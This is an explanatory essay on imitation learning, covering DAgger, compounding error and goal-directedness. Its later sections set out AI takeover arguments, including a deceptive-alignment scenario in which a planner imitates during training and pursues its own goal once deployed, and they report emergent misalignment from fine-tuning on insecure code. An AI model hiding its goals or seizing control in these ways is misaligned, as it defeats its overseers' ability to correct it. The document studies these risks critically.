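On Robomimic, a fixed delay was not enough to match chunking. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a chunking policy also acts like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from observations of several different ages. To test this, they took a policy trained to predict chunks and chose the delay at random for each step, which recovered most or all of the benefit of chunking. This method also matched or exceeded chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, each with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials per method. But delayed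 policies could not match chunking at control rates of 50 to 60 actions per second.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that carrying out long chunks of actions mainly helps policies with short memories copy experts whose actions depend on the past. In a simulated furniture task, the robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop. One scripted expert used only the current and previous states. A second version also followed hidden plans, paused for up to 16 steps and repeated some movements. The learners saw two images, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again.

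Policies that copied the first expert did best when they looked again after every action, while those that copied the second did best with action chunks of intermediate length. In three other tasks, the team compared human demonstrations with those of experts that did not rely on the past, and found the same difference. When policies trained on history-dependent demonstrations looked again too often, they tended to hover over the table leg or repeat an alignment movement without moving on.

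Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy copying the first expert did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that compounding mattered. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length changed little, and three rounds of expert corrections, each adding 40 demonstrations, also had little effect on it.

A longer memory had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two images carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate rose from 75% with two images to 90% with eight. That test had only 20 trials per setting, and the confidence intervals overlap.

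Zeng and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even when the expert did not rely on the past. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment used too little data, or that keeping only the successful runs of an expert that often failed made its behavior appear to depend on the past. The amount of data may also partly explain why their results differ from those of Lazzati and colleagues, who used 50 demonstrations per task on Libero. Zeng and colleagues compared memory and compounding error directly on only one simulated task, so their comparison doesn't show which matters more for robots in general.

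A short memory is a form of misspecification, because a policy that receives only two images cannot represent an expert who counts to 16. The emphasis on memory therefore fits Song and colleagues' view that much of the problem arises when the learner cannot match the expert.

### What design cannot remove

Errors can compound when a policy learns from limited recordings and acts in sequence, but how much they compound depends heavily on design. Engineers can give the policy better sensors and a longer memory, add a controller that keeps the machine stable, or disturb the demonstrations so that they include recoveries from errors.

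A better learning algorithm can't supply information that the recordings lack. If a machine is unstable and the expert never leaves a narrow path, the data may fit two machines that need opposite corrections. Inferring a goal from the same recordings would not solve the problem, because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds also apply to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner cannot practice on the machine. The engineer needs different data, such as demonstrations with added disturbances or records of what the expert would do in situations the learner has reached.

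## How do an expert's corrections help, and do they give the learner a goal?

Engineers who want better recordings have to guess which mistakes a policy will make. With DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, they don't have to guess, because the policy acts first and the expert then says what the policy should have done. Researchers call the result on-policy data because it comes from situations that the policy's own actions bring about.

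### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues describe the method as a loop. In its simplest version, an engineer does the following:

1. Record the expert performing the task.
2. Train a policy on all the data gathered so far, by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Run the new policy and store every state it reaches.
4. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the data, keeping everything older.
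6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
7. Test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one.

The learner stays in control during step 3, and the expert's answers serve only as training examples. Early policies can be very poor, so an engineer may let the expert act at random moments, less often each round.

Keeping the old data matters for the theory. Under certain conditions on the loss, a learner that retrains on all the data so far has "no regret", meaning that its average error over many rounds approaches that of the single policy that would have done best across all the rounds. DAgger measures each policy's error in the states that policy reached, so if some policy could do well on the combined data, at least one policy in the series must do about as well in its own states.

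### The bound, and where it stops helping

Suppose that a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states that the policy itself reaches. (In the bound for plain cloning, e was the error rate in the expert's states.) As before, u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. Then

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTe.

The proof hands control to the policy one step at a time:

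1. Start with the expert taking all T steps, at an expected cost of J(expert).
2. Let the policy take the first step and the expert the rest. The expected cost rises by at most u times the chance that the policy's first action is wrong.
3. Let the policy take the first two steps. Only the second action differs from the previous arrangement, and the expert still takes over right after it. The cost again rises by at most u times the chance of a wrong action at that step.
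4. Continue until the policy takes every step. The chances of a wrong action add up to Te, so the cost has risen by at most uTe in all.

With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 1 if u = 1, and at most 60 if a mistake can lose 60 steps (u = 60). If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about 1,000 and so is the bound, which then equals T²e, the bound for plain cloning. This bound is uninformative because a run of 1,000 steps can't lose more than 1,000 steps.

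Spencer and colleagues give examples in which the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. If the expert needs k steps to get back on track, DAgger's extra loss is of order kTe. If getting back on track is impossible, every imitation method can lose as much as T²e.

The guarantee also requires that some available policy fit the expert's answers in all the states gathered, including the unusual ones that early policies reach. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly with uT, although far fewer have been enough in practice.

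Corrections may also add little when the learner can represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues proved that if the learner uses one rule throughout the run, asking the expert online cannot in general improve on cloning with log loss. They still expect real benefits in practice, and one explanation they explore is that corrections help a learner that can't represent the expert. The 2024 paper *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* shows that a version of DAgger in which the expert annotates whole runs needs no more data than cloning, even when mistakes are unrecoverable.

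### Results in games and simulated traffic

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where the kart could fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear policy that received a 25-by-19-pixel image and steered five times a second. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 examples, to the training data.

Plain cloning again did not improve with more laps, which were all much alike. After 5 rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never did. With an earlier method, which mixed policies from different rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. At five examples a second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of a person's time.

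In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also reached those positions, but the planner supplied the correct actions for them, and the policies learned to get free. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, Mario traveled an average of about 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the planner controlled him part of the time in the early rounds. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so on average the corrected policy still stopped well short of the end.

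Researchers still use DAgger for driving. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (*RoG-DAgger*, 2026) used a version of it to improve SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images, in the CARLA simulator. On long routes, SimLingo's driving score doubled from 22 to 44, and the share of the route it completed rose from 70% to 88%. On shorter routes, its success rate rose from 67.3% to 73.5%.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a car could have recovered by following the expert's plan in the moments before a collision. About 30% of the plans still led to a crash. The expert, a program called PDM-Lite, mostly braked along a fixed route, and sometimes there was no longer room to stop. They therefore let the expert consider swerving as well, and had it take over near an estimated "point of no return", the last state from which at least one of its plans avoids the collision. The estimate is rough because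 the simulated forecast assumes that other road users do not react.

PDM-Lite drove better than the modified expert, but its corrections helped SimLingo less. On its own, PDM-Lite successfully completed 92.3% of the shorter routes, compared with 81.8% for the modified expert. Conventional DAgger with PDM-Lite left SimLingo's success rate at 66.7%, no higher than before. One likely reason is that PDM-Lite reacts to vehicles that SimLingo's camera can't see, while the modified expert ignores them. The two setups also differed in when the expert took over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert.

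### Does DAgger give the learner a goal?

Every label in DAgger's data is still an action that the expert chose. Each round of training minimizes disagreement with a fixed set of these labels, without using a reward. If a mechanic reverses the steering linkage after training ends, the policy will drive off the road, just as a cloned policy would. If training resumes, the expert will notice the problem and provide different labels, but that adjustment comes from the expert, who wants the car to stay on the road.

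DAgger is designed to produce a policy with a low error in the states that the policy itself reaches, rather than in the states the expert reaches. A policy can achieve this by matching the expert closely, or by reaching states where the expert is easy to match.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a car learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert always says to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps. One car stays on the road but differs from the expert at 20 steps, each of which carries a penalty of 1. Another car drives off the cliff at the first step and agrees with the expert at the remaining 999.

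| Car | Disagreements with the expert in its own states | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the road | 20 (2%) | 20 |
| Drives off the cliff | 1 (0.1%) | 1,000 |

The second car is twenty times better if judged only by its agreement with the expert. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, because u is about 1,000 near a cliff. Plain cloning would be unlikely to produce this car, because a policy that turns toward the edge whenever the road is in view would differ from almost every recording.

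DAgger could arrive at such a policy because of the mix of states in its data. Suppose that each run lasts 1,000 steps, that the expert's first run stays on the road, and that in each of the next nine rounds the car goes over the edge after ten steps. The data then hold 1,090 road states and 8,910 mid-air states. A policy too simple to fit both kinds will tend to fit the mid-air states, because they make up 89% of the data. Something milder may have happened in the Mario experiment, where Ross and colleagues suspect that their simplest version did slightly worse because its early rounds contained so many examples of Mario stuck in one place. Each round of training only fits the policy to the data already collected, so nothing in the process rewards falling or getting stuck.

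Choosing the final policy is different because it can select a policy partly for what its actions brought about, which consequence-invariant training would forbid. If the engineer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the one that agrees best with the expert in its own runs, they will choose the car that drives off the cliff. This selection is weak, since there are perhaps 20 candidates. The engineer can also leave it out, and Ross and colleagues note that the same guarantee holds for a policy drawn at random from the series.

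### Hidden incentives to change one's own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of selection more generally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A cloned car's drift out of its lane fits the definition, although this makes the car's task harder. They were interested in shifts that make the task easier, and in when a learner comes to exploit them.

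They call an incentive present if causing the shift would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would come to exploit it, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. In the cliff example, an incentive to drive off is present once the car is scored on its agreement with the expert in the states the car itself reaches. Whether that incentive is revealed depends on the training procedure.

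In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for both on any single step is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other number will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the other number's variance from the next penalty. Over many steps, guessing this way lowers the expected total penalty whenever that variance is greater than 0.25.

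The programs almost never learned the trick through ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the penalty was unchanged, the programs then often used the trick, especially when there were many copies and the replacements were frequent.

Leaving out the outer loop is not a complete safeguard. In another test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward and raised its reward on the next move. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the program should have defected. But when it was trained with a standard reinforcement learning method and no outer loop, it still kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its successive moves were usually the same, so training credited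 cooperation with rewards that the previous cooperative move had earned.

These programs are tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built them so that the trick would be easy to find. The experiments show that selection can have this effect, but they give little evidence of how often it happens in real systems. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop similarly produced more accurate predictions and faster, larger changes in users' interests. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, mostly solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the recommender.

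A team can add an outer loop to imitation learning without planning to. If it trains many cloned policies, runs them all and keeps the one that stays closest to the expert, it is selecting policies by how they perform, even if each one trained on fixed recordings. The selected policy still need not have a goal. Selection gave the program that predicted two numbers behavior that looks strategic, but the program consisted of two stored values and took no input, so it could not have chosen its guesses for their effects.

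### Asking the expert when unsure

DAgger has to let the learner make mistakes in order to correct them. That is acceptable in a game that puts the kart back on the track, but not on a real cliff road. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for settings that never restart. It asks for help before it acts, and it works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of possible models of the demonstrator (their word for the expert), and updates the probability of each model as it sees the demonstrator act.
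2. At each step it considers only the most probable models. A threshold, α, decides how many.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
4. It acts with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one model gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and a right turn 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

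Their main theorem is that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it considers. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An action can become more likely only because the imitator sometimes asks the demonstrator to choose. If the chance of asking is q, the action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a run, so the result depends on questions becoming rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that they do, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite.

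The theorem's numerical limit is extremely loose. With two possible actions, a run of 1,000 steps, a prior probability of one half for the true model, and α = 0.05, the limit falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The theorem is more useful for things the demonstrator would never do. The imitator will never do them either, provided that the true model stays among those it considers, which has at least a 90% chance of happening with these numbers.

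A small simulation gave much better results than the limit suggests. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the person who normally did the job. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. A client needed a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the decisions. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

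This imitator has no score for outcomes and no information about which events are dangerous, so it relies on the demonstrator's habit of avoiding them. But the demonstrator has to be available at any moment, and one of the imitator's models has to match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that exact models are often unrealistic. Their guarantee doesn't cover the case where no model matches, which is the main reason to want corrections.

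### Scoring outcomes

Another remedy for the cliff problem, Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), uses the expert to show the learner how serious its mistakes are. In each practice run, the current policy acts until a randomly chosen moment. The learner then tries some action, the expert finishes the run, and the engineer records the total penalty from that action onward. Training favors actions that lead to low totals. A slight difference in steering near the cliff might add 1 to the total, while going over the edge adds a penalty for every remaining step, even with the expert driving.

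AggreVaTe needs much more of the expert's time for each example than DAgger does. DAgger can get 1,000 labeled states from a run of 1,000 steps. In its basic form, AggreVaTe gets one example from the same run, and the expert drives for about 500 steps to produce it. Someone also has to define the cost function, and trying out actions near a real cliff is dangerous.

Ross and Bagnell suggest training a predictor of the cost that follows each action and having the policy take the action with the lowest predicted cost. This comes closer to giving the learner a goal, because comparing actions by their expected effect on an outcome is a large part of being goal-directed. But if the steering linkage were reversed, the policy would not adjust until it had new cost data.

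Ross and Bagnell also describe how the method can fail. Suppose two roads lead to the destination, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer one that the learner could drive safely. The expert always drives the ridge safely, but every policy available to the learner would eventually fall off it. The recorded outcome scores assume that the expert will take over, so the ridge scores better than the longer road. The learner therefore heads for the ridge and eventually falls. The outcome score causes this failure because it reflects the expert's abilities rather than the learner's.

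Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring what happens when the learner stays in control. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how it affects collisions. The researchers trained a driving policy to copy human drivers, then continued its training with different mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, using photorealistic reconstructions of 3,968 risky traffic scenes. They tested the resulting policies in 337 other scenes. The reward penalized collisions with moving or fixed obstacles and large departures from the human driver's position or heading.

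| Further training (reinforcement learning : imitation) | Collision ratio | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 : 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

The best mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning reduced collisions by about 60% compared with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also reduced them, but the car strayed 45% further from the human's path. Practice in the states the car itself reached does not seem to explain the improvement, because when Gao and colleagues removed only the penalty for hitting moving obstacles, the collision ratio was 0.238, about the same as for imitation alone. One limitation is that the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car.

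Outcome scores can also mislead readers. A car that barely moves, for example, will seldom leave the road. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, a 2026 paper on a driving model, reinforcement learning cut the rate at which the car left the road from 24.0% to 12.0%, but the paper warns that safety scores need to be read together with progress.

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning only with more copying of fixed recordings, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would beat corrections. Other driving studies suggest that corrections can do about as well. *OPTED* (2026) fine-tuned two driving models on a teacher's answers for situations the models themselves had reached, and matched reinforcement learning with a fraction of the resources. Zhong and colleagues' corrected model succeeded on 73.5% of the shorter routes, compared with 73.7% for TakeVLA, which combines expert takeovers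 with reinforcement learning.

Human corrections can be imperfect too. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used records of people taking over from a deployed driving model. Training the model to imitate these takeovers directly raised its success rate in difficult simulated scenarios from 70.9% to 75.3%, and refining the takeovers before imitation raised it to 81.6%. Optimizing preset objectives instead worked slightly better when the car had to pass oncoming traffic, but helped less in the other scenarios.

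### What the remedies cost

DAgger and the cautious imitator both work without an outcome objective.

| Remedy | Outcome score in training? | Expert's time | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | No | An answer for each state in the practice runs | The learner has to make mistakes, and its behavior shapes its own data |
| Asking when unsure | No | On call throughout, with fewer questions over time | The guarantee fails if no model matches the expert |
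| AggreVaTe | Yes | Finishes each practice run | The learner may attempt what only the expert can do |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | None after the first recordings | Errors in the reward or the simulator |

Expert time is often the limiting factor. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that the need for manual labels restricts how widely engineers can use DAgger. Its method for predicting vehicle paths lets the model drift in simulation, then trains it toward the path in the original recording. This needs neither a reward nor new expert labels. But a good driver starting from the new position might not take the recorded path.

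Corrections can be enough when the learner can undo its mistakes, and they were enough for the kart. Otherwise the learner has to avoid the mistakes, and knowing the outcome of an action helps with that. But the learner doesn't need to receive an outcome score itself. Zhong and colleagues' expert simulated its plans, discarded those that ended in a collision when it could find a better one, and gave the learner the rest as ordinary examples to copy.

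## Does a cloned policy really lack a goal?

The argument from compounding errors assumes that a behavior-cloned policy has no objective of its own. Knowing how the policy was trained isn't enough to tell whether this is true, because training without an explicit goal might still produce a system that pursues one. Checking the assumption requires a test that the trained policy could pass or fail.

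### Goals and habits

Rohin Shah's post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that an agent is goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe in exactly the same way. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of stored moves. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps playing moves that used to win.

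Shah rules out trivial goals such as "follow this exact policy", though he admits he doesn't know how to distinguish trivial goals from other goals in theory.

The lookup table resembles what psychologists call a habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes habits as behavior that changes little when the outcome is no longer worth having.

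Suppose a car trained to copy a human driver steers well near the center of its lane and badly everywhere else. Near the center, it would steer the same way whether it was trying to stay in its lane or repeating what the driver did. A meter to the right of center, a car trying to stay in its lane would turn left. This car doesn't, so its lane-keeping looks like a habit.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

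MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea of prediction into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function U, which scores outcomes.
2. Construct a family of model agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, written β. Each one behaves as randomly as its level of success on U allows.
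3. Find the model agent that best predicts what the real system does.
4. Measure how much better its predictions are than random guessing.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))],

where π_β is the model agent with competence β, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the policy's decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice between two actions, it runs from 0 to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

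To apply the measure to the car, suppose that each decision is a choice between steering toward the center and steering away from it, and that we score each decision separately. The car steers toward the center 99% of the time when it is near the center and chooses at random when it is not.

| Where the car makes its decisions | Average score per decision (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|
| Always near the center | 0.64 |
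| Half near the center, half away from it | 0.13 |
| Always away from the center | 0 |

The policy is the same in all three rows. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early action sends them to different places. Compounding error sends a cloned car off course in this way. The researchers suggest that a true goal might still predict a system's behavior when its situation changes, while a spurious one would predict it only in familiar situations, but they leave this to future work.

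The score is also easy to misread. A car that always steered further away from the center would score 0.69, because the measure treats consistent avoidance of a goal like consistent pursuit. The score is also less informative when the task is easy. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, even the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because success by accident had become easier. Similarly, a car's score on a straight, wide road would reveal little about its aims. A low score may also only mean that the researcher tested the wrong goal.

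### Lack of aim or lack of ability?

A student driver on a first lesson may badly want to stay in the lane and still leave it. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a system's performance with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose that random steering keeps the car in its lane 10% of the time and the clone manages 60%. If the clone is capable of 90%, it has gained 50 of a possible 80 percentage points over random steering, so its score is about 0.63. But if the network can't detect where the car is once it has left the center, 60% may be the best it can do, which would make its score 1. The same driving can therefore count as partial or full pursuit of the goal, depending on what the network could have done.

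The measure was meant for language models that receive a task as part of their input. A lane-keeping clone receives no task, so a score of 1 would show only that the car did as well as it could on a goal the observer supplied. Language models, at least, do not always make full use of their abilities on the task they are given. In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on building towers from simulated blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when it was one part of a larger task.

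In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a target square in a grid. Its behaviour looks like a mixture of pursuing a goal and following a habit. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. But it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs with no door, and 67% of the time when the useless key lay on one of two equally short routes.

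Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small models that decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and some of the agent's planned moves. An engineer could look for similar representations in a cloned driving policy. Finding the car's lane position would not be enough to show that the policy has a goal, because a reflex could use that too. Stronger evidence would be a representation of where each steering command leads, and a choice among commands that depends on it.

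A small network that turns one camera image into one steering command probably does lack a goal, because nothing in its training required it to compare where different commands would take the car. This is less certain for networks that copy more complicated behavior.

### Can a system copy a planner without planning?

Shah offered imitation learning as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. A reader objected that the people it would copy are goal-directed, so to predict what they would do in a situation that the recordings don't cover, the imitator seems to need the same kind of computation that they perform. The reader added that an imitator that can't cope with new situations seems more like a tool than an agent.

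Shah replied that an imitator would be goal-directed only to the extent that people are. He also suspected that goals adopted from someone else differ from an agent's own. An assistant that helps a person pursue one goal, then switches when the person switches, seems less attached to either goal than to whatever the person wants. Shah expected such an assistant to have less reason to gather power or protect itself.

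Another reader asked whether Shah meant a finished network or one that continues training. A finished network that had copied someone pursuing the first goal would probably keep pursuing it after the person had moved on, unless it had also learned the reasoning behind the change. Shah agreed and said he had meant a system that keeps learning. The argument from compounding errors concerns a finished network trained on fixed recordings, so Shah's defense doesn't apply to it. Shah apparently also wrote a later comment under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, in which he said he would "no longer call it 'not goal-directed'" when an AI pursues other agents' goals, though he still thought the distinction important.

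Drift is difficult to use as evidence about goals. The best behavioral evidence that a clone lacks a goal is its failure to correct its own errors in unfamiliar situations. But a clone that fails in this way is weak, and its failures may reveal little about more capable systems. A clone strong enough to recover wherever it ends up doesn't provide this evidence, and it may recover because it has acquired the expert's goal.

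The dilemma has a gap, because recovery doesn't always require a goal. A car could follow the rule "turn left in proportion to how far you are to the right of center, and do the reverse on the other side". It would return to its lane from almost anywhere, but if a mechanic reversed the steering linkage, the same rule would drive it off the road. Pomerleau's van may have learned a similar rule from the shifted images.

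Simple rules like this one are harder to find in more varied tasks. Storing a separate response for every situation also soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no features produce about a million combinations and 40 produce about a trillion. In such tasks, predicting what would achieve the expert's aim may be the most compact way to predict what the expert would do. How often training produces that solution is an empirical question.

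### Could a goal take over a powerful imitator?

A copied human goal might be harmless. The greater worry is that a powerful imitator could acquire a goal that its demonstrators never had and act on it. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator might cause human extinction, most of which involve some inner process taking over the imitator's behavior. They attribute one of them, the simplicity-of-optimality argument, to David Krueger. It runs as follows:

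1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find that some of the human actions in its data are most simply described as the best way to achieve X.
3. In similar situations, it will then pursue X in the best possible way.
4. For many goals, the best possible way includes taking control of humanity, to make sure that nothing interferes.

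Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. They argue that no human action looks like part of a perfect plan to take over the world as a precaution, so a capable imitator should easily distinguish human behavior from such a plan. Even if people acted optimally in a few situations, the imitator would have to account for all its data. A model that copies people in most situations but switches to perfect planning in a few would be more cumbersome than one that copies people throughout. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, they expect an advanced learner to make that change.

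This is persuasive about plans for world domination, but less so about ordinary goals. Suppose that a very precise driver records hours of travel on an empty road. "Keep to the center of the lane" and "drive as this person drives" fit the recordings almost equally well. If a parked van blocked half the lane, the person would go around it, but a learner following the simpler rule would stay in the center. The recordings contain no such case, so they would not prompt the learner to correct that rule.

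The deceptive-alignment argument doesn't need the data to be ambiguous about what people do. It starts from a planner that knows what its trainers want and hides its own goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, whose examples, they point out, concern reinforcement learning rather than imitation:

1. Training might produce a network that simply works out what a person would do and does it.
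2. It might instead produce a network containing a planner with a goal of its own. The planner understands that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training alters the network according to its outputs, and that its outputs will later affect the world.
3. During training, the planner has the network imitate people accurately, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. Once people put the network to use, the planner pursues its own goal.
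5. Both networks fit the recordings equally well, so accuracy during training can't tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter make two objections. First, the planner's beliefs about its situation have no obvious source, because during training it sees only recordings and never observes its outputs affecting the outside world. Second, training favors a planner only because it helps the network predict well, and to do that the planner can treat the network's calculation as its entire environment, which ends when the calculation does.

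They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. For the deception to work, some other part of the network must already calculate what a person would do, and the planner only has to approve the result. A component that always approved would work equally well. Each round of training also adjusts many of the network's weights, and a planner whose only useful choice is to approve cannot control those adjustments. Training should therefore gradually remove the planner or reuse its part of the network for something more useful.

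If the planner and the imitating part share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect a similar result. They compare this to a network that learns to name both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If engineers then train it only on pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to name artists.

They don't consider this second objection decisive, because it depends on how engineers build the network. The first objection is strongest when the network is trained on fixed recordings. With DAgger, later training data come from situations that the learner's own actions brought about, so the data contain traces of its effects on the world. These traces fall far short of an understanding of the training process, but they leave the learner less isolated than the first objection assumes.

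Cohen and Hutter trace the other four arguments to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen and the researcher Paul Christiano.

| Argument | How things might go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that decides what to think about seeks more resources in order to predict better | It has only ever seen its choices affect the calculation, so it has no reason to plan beyond it |
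| Cartesian demon | The imitator suspects that intelligent beings are producing its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" it expects from them | The same data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
| Character destiny | The imitator takes itself to be the AI in a story about an AI takeover and continues the story | A human author couldn't write a plan that would work in the real world |
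| Rational subroutine | Simulating people who plan requires a planner, which starts to plan for itself | The planner's plans have no effect unless something carries them out |

### What if the imitation is inaccurate?

Cohen and Hutter also rely on the expectation that an advanced imitator "will likely imitate humans well", which drift puts in doubt. Better networks and more data can reduce drift, but no recording shows what a person would do with total control over humanity.

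Cohen and Hutter could answer that an imitator would first have to gain that control, which would already be very unlike a human. An imitator that had only drifted from human behavior would also be unlikely to carry out a long and difficult plan by accident. To be dangerous, it would have to stay capable after it stopped resembling a person, and compounding errors explain only how it could lose the resemblance.

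Another risk arises when imitation is only part of a system. Developers commonly train a language model to predict text, then continue with reinforcement learning and penalize the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the original model is a Bayesian imitator, one that weighs many hypotheses about a trusted person. An agent that stays close to the imitator may still act unlike the person. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though an exact version would need an impractical amount of computation.

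### Language models that copy insecure code

Fine-tuned language models provide some evidence about what copying can produce in a large network. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on a fixed set of example answers. As in behavior cloning, the model receives no reward and doesn't learn from its own attempts.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

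The educational examples also contained insecure code, so if the models had learned only to reproduce flawed programs, the stated purpose should have made little difference. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of author who would hand over unsafe code without saying so, and a table of stored responses could not generalize in that way.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined what had changed inside the models and found several patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" pattern most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning and in models that had received no safety training, so neither supervised copying nor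 the loss of earlier safety training is necessary for it.

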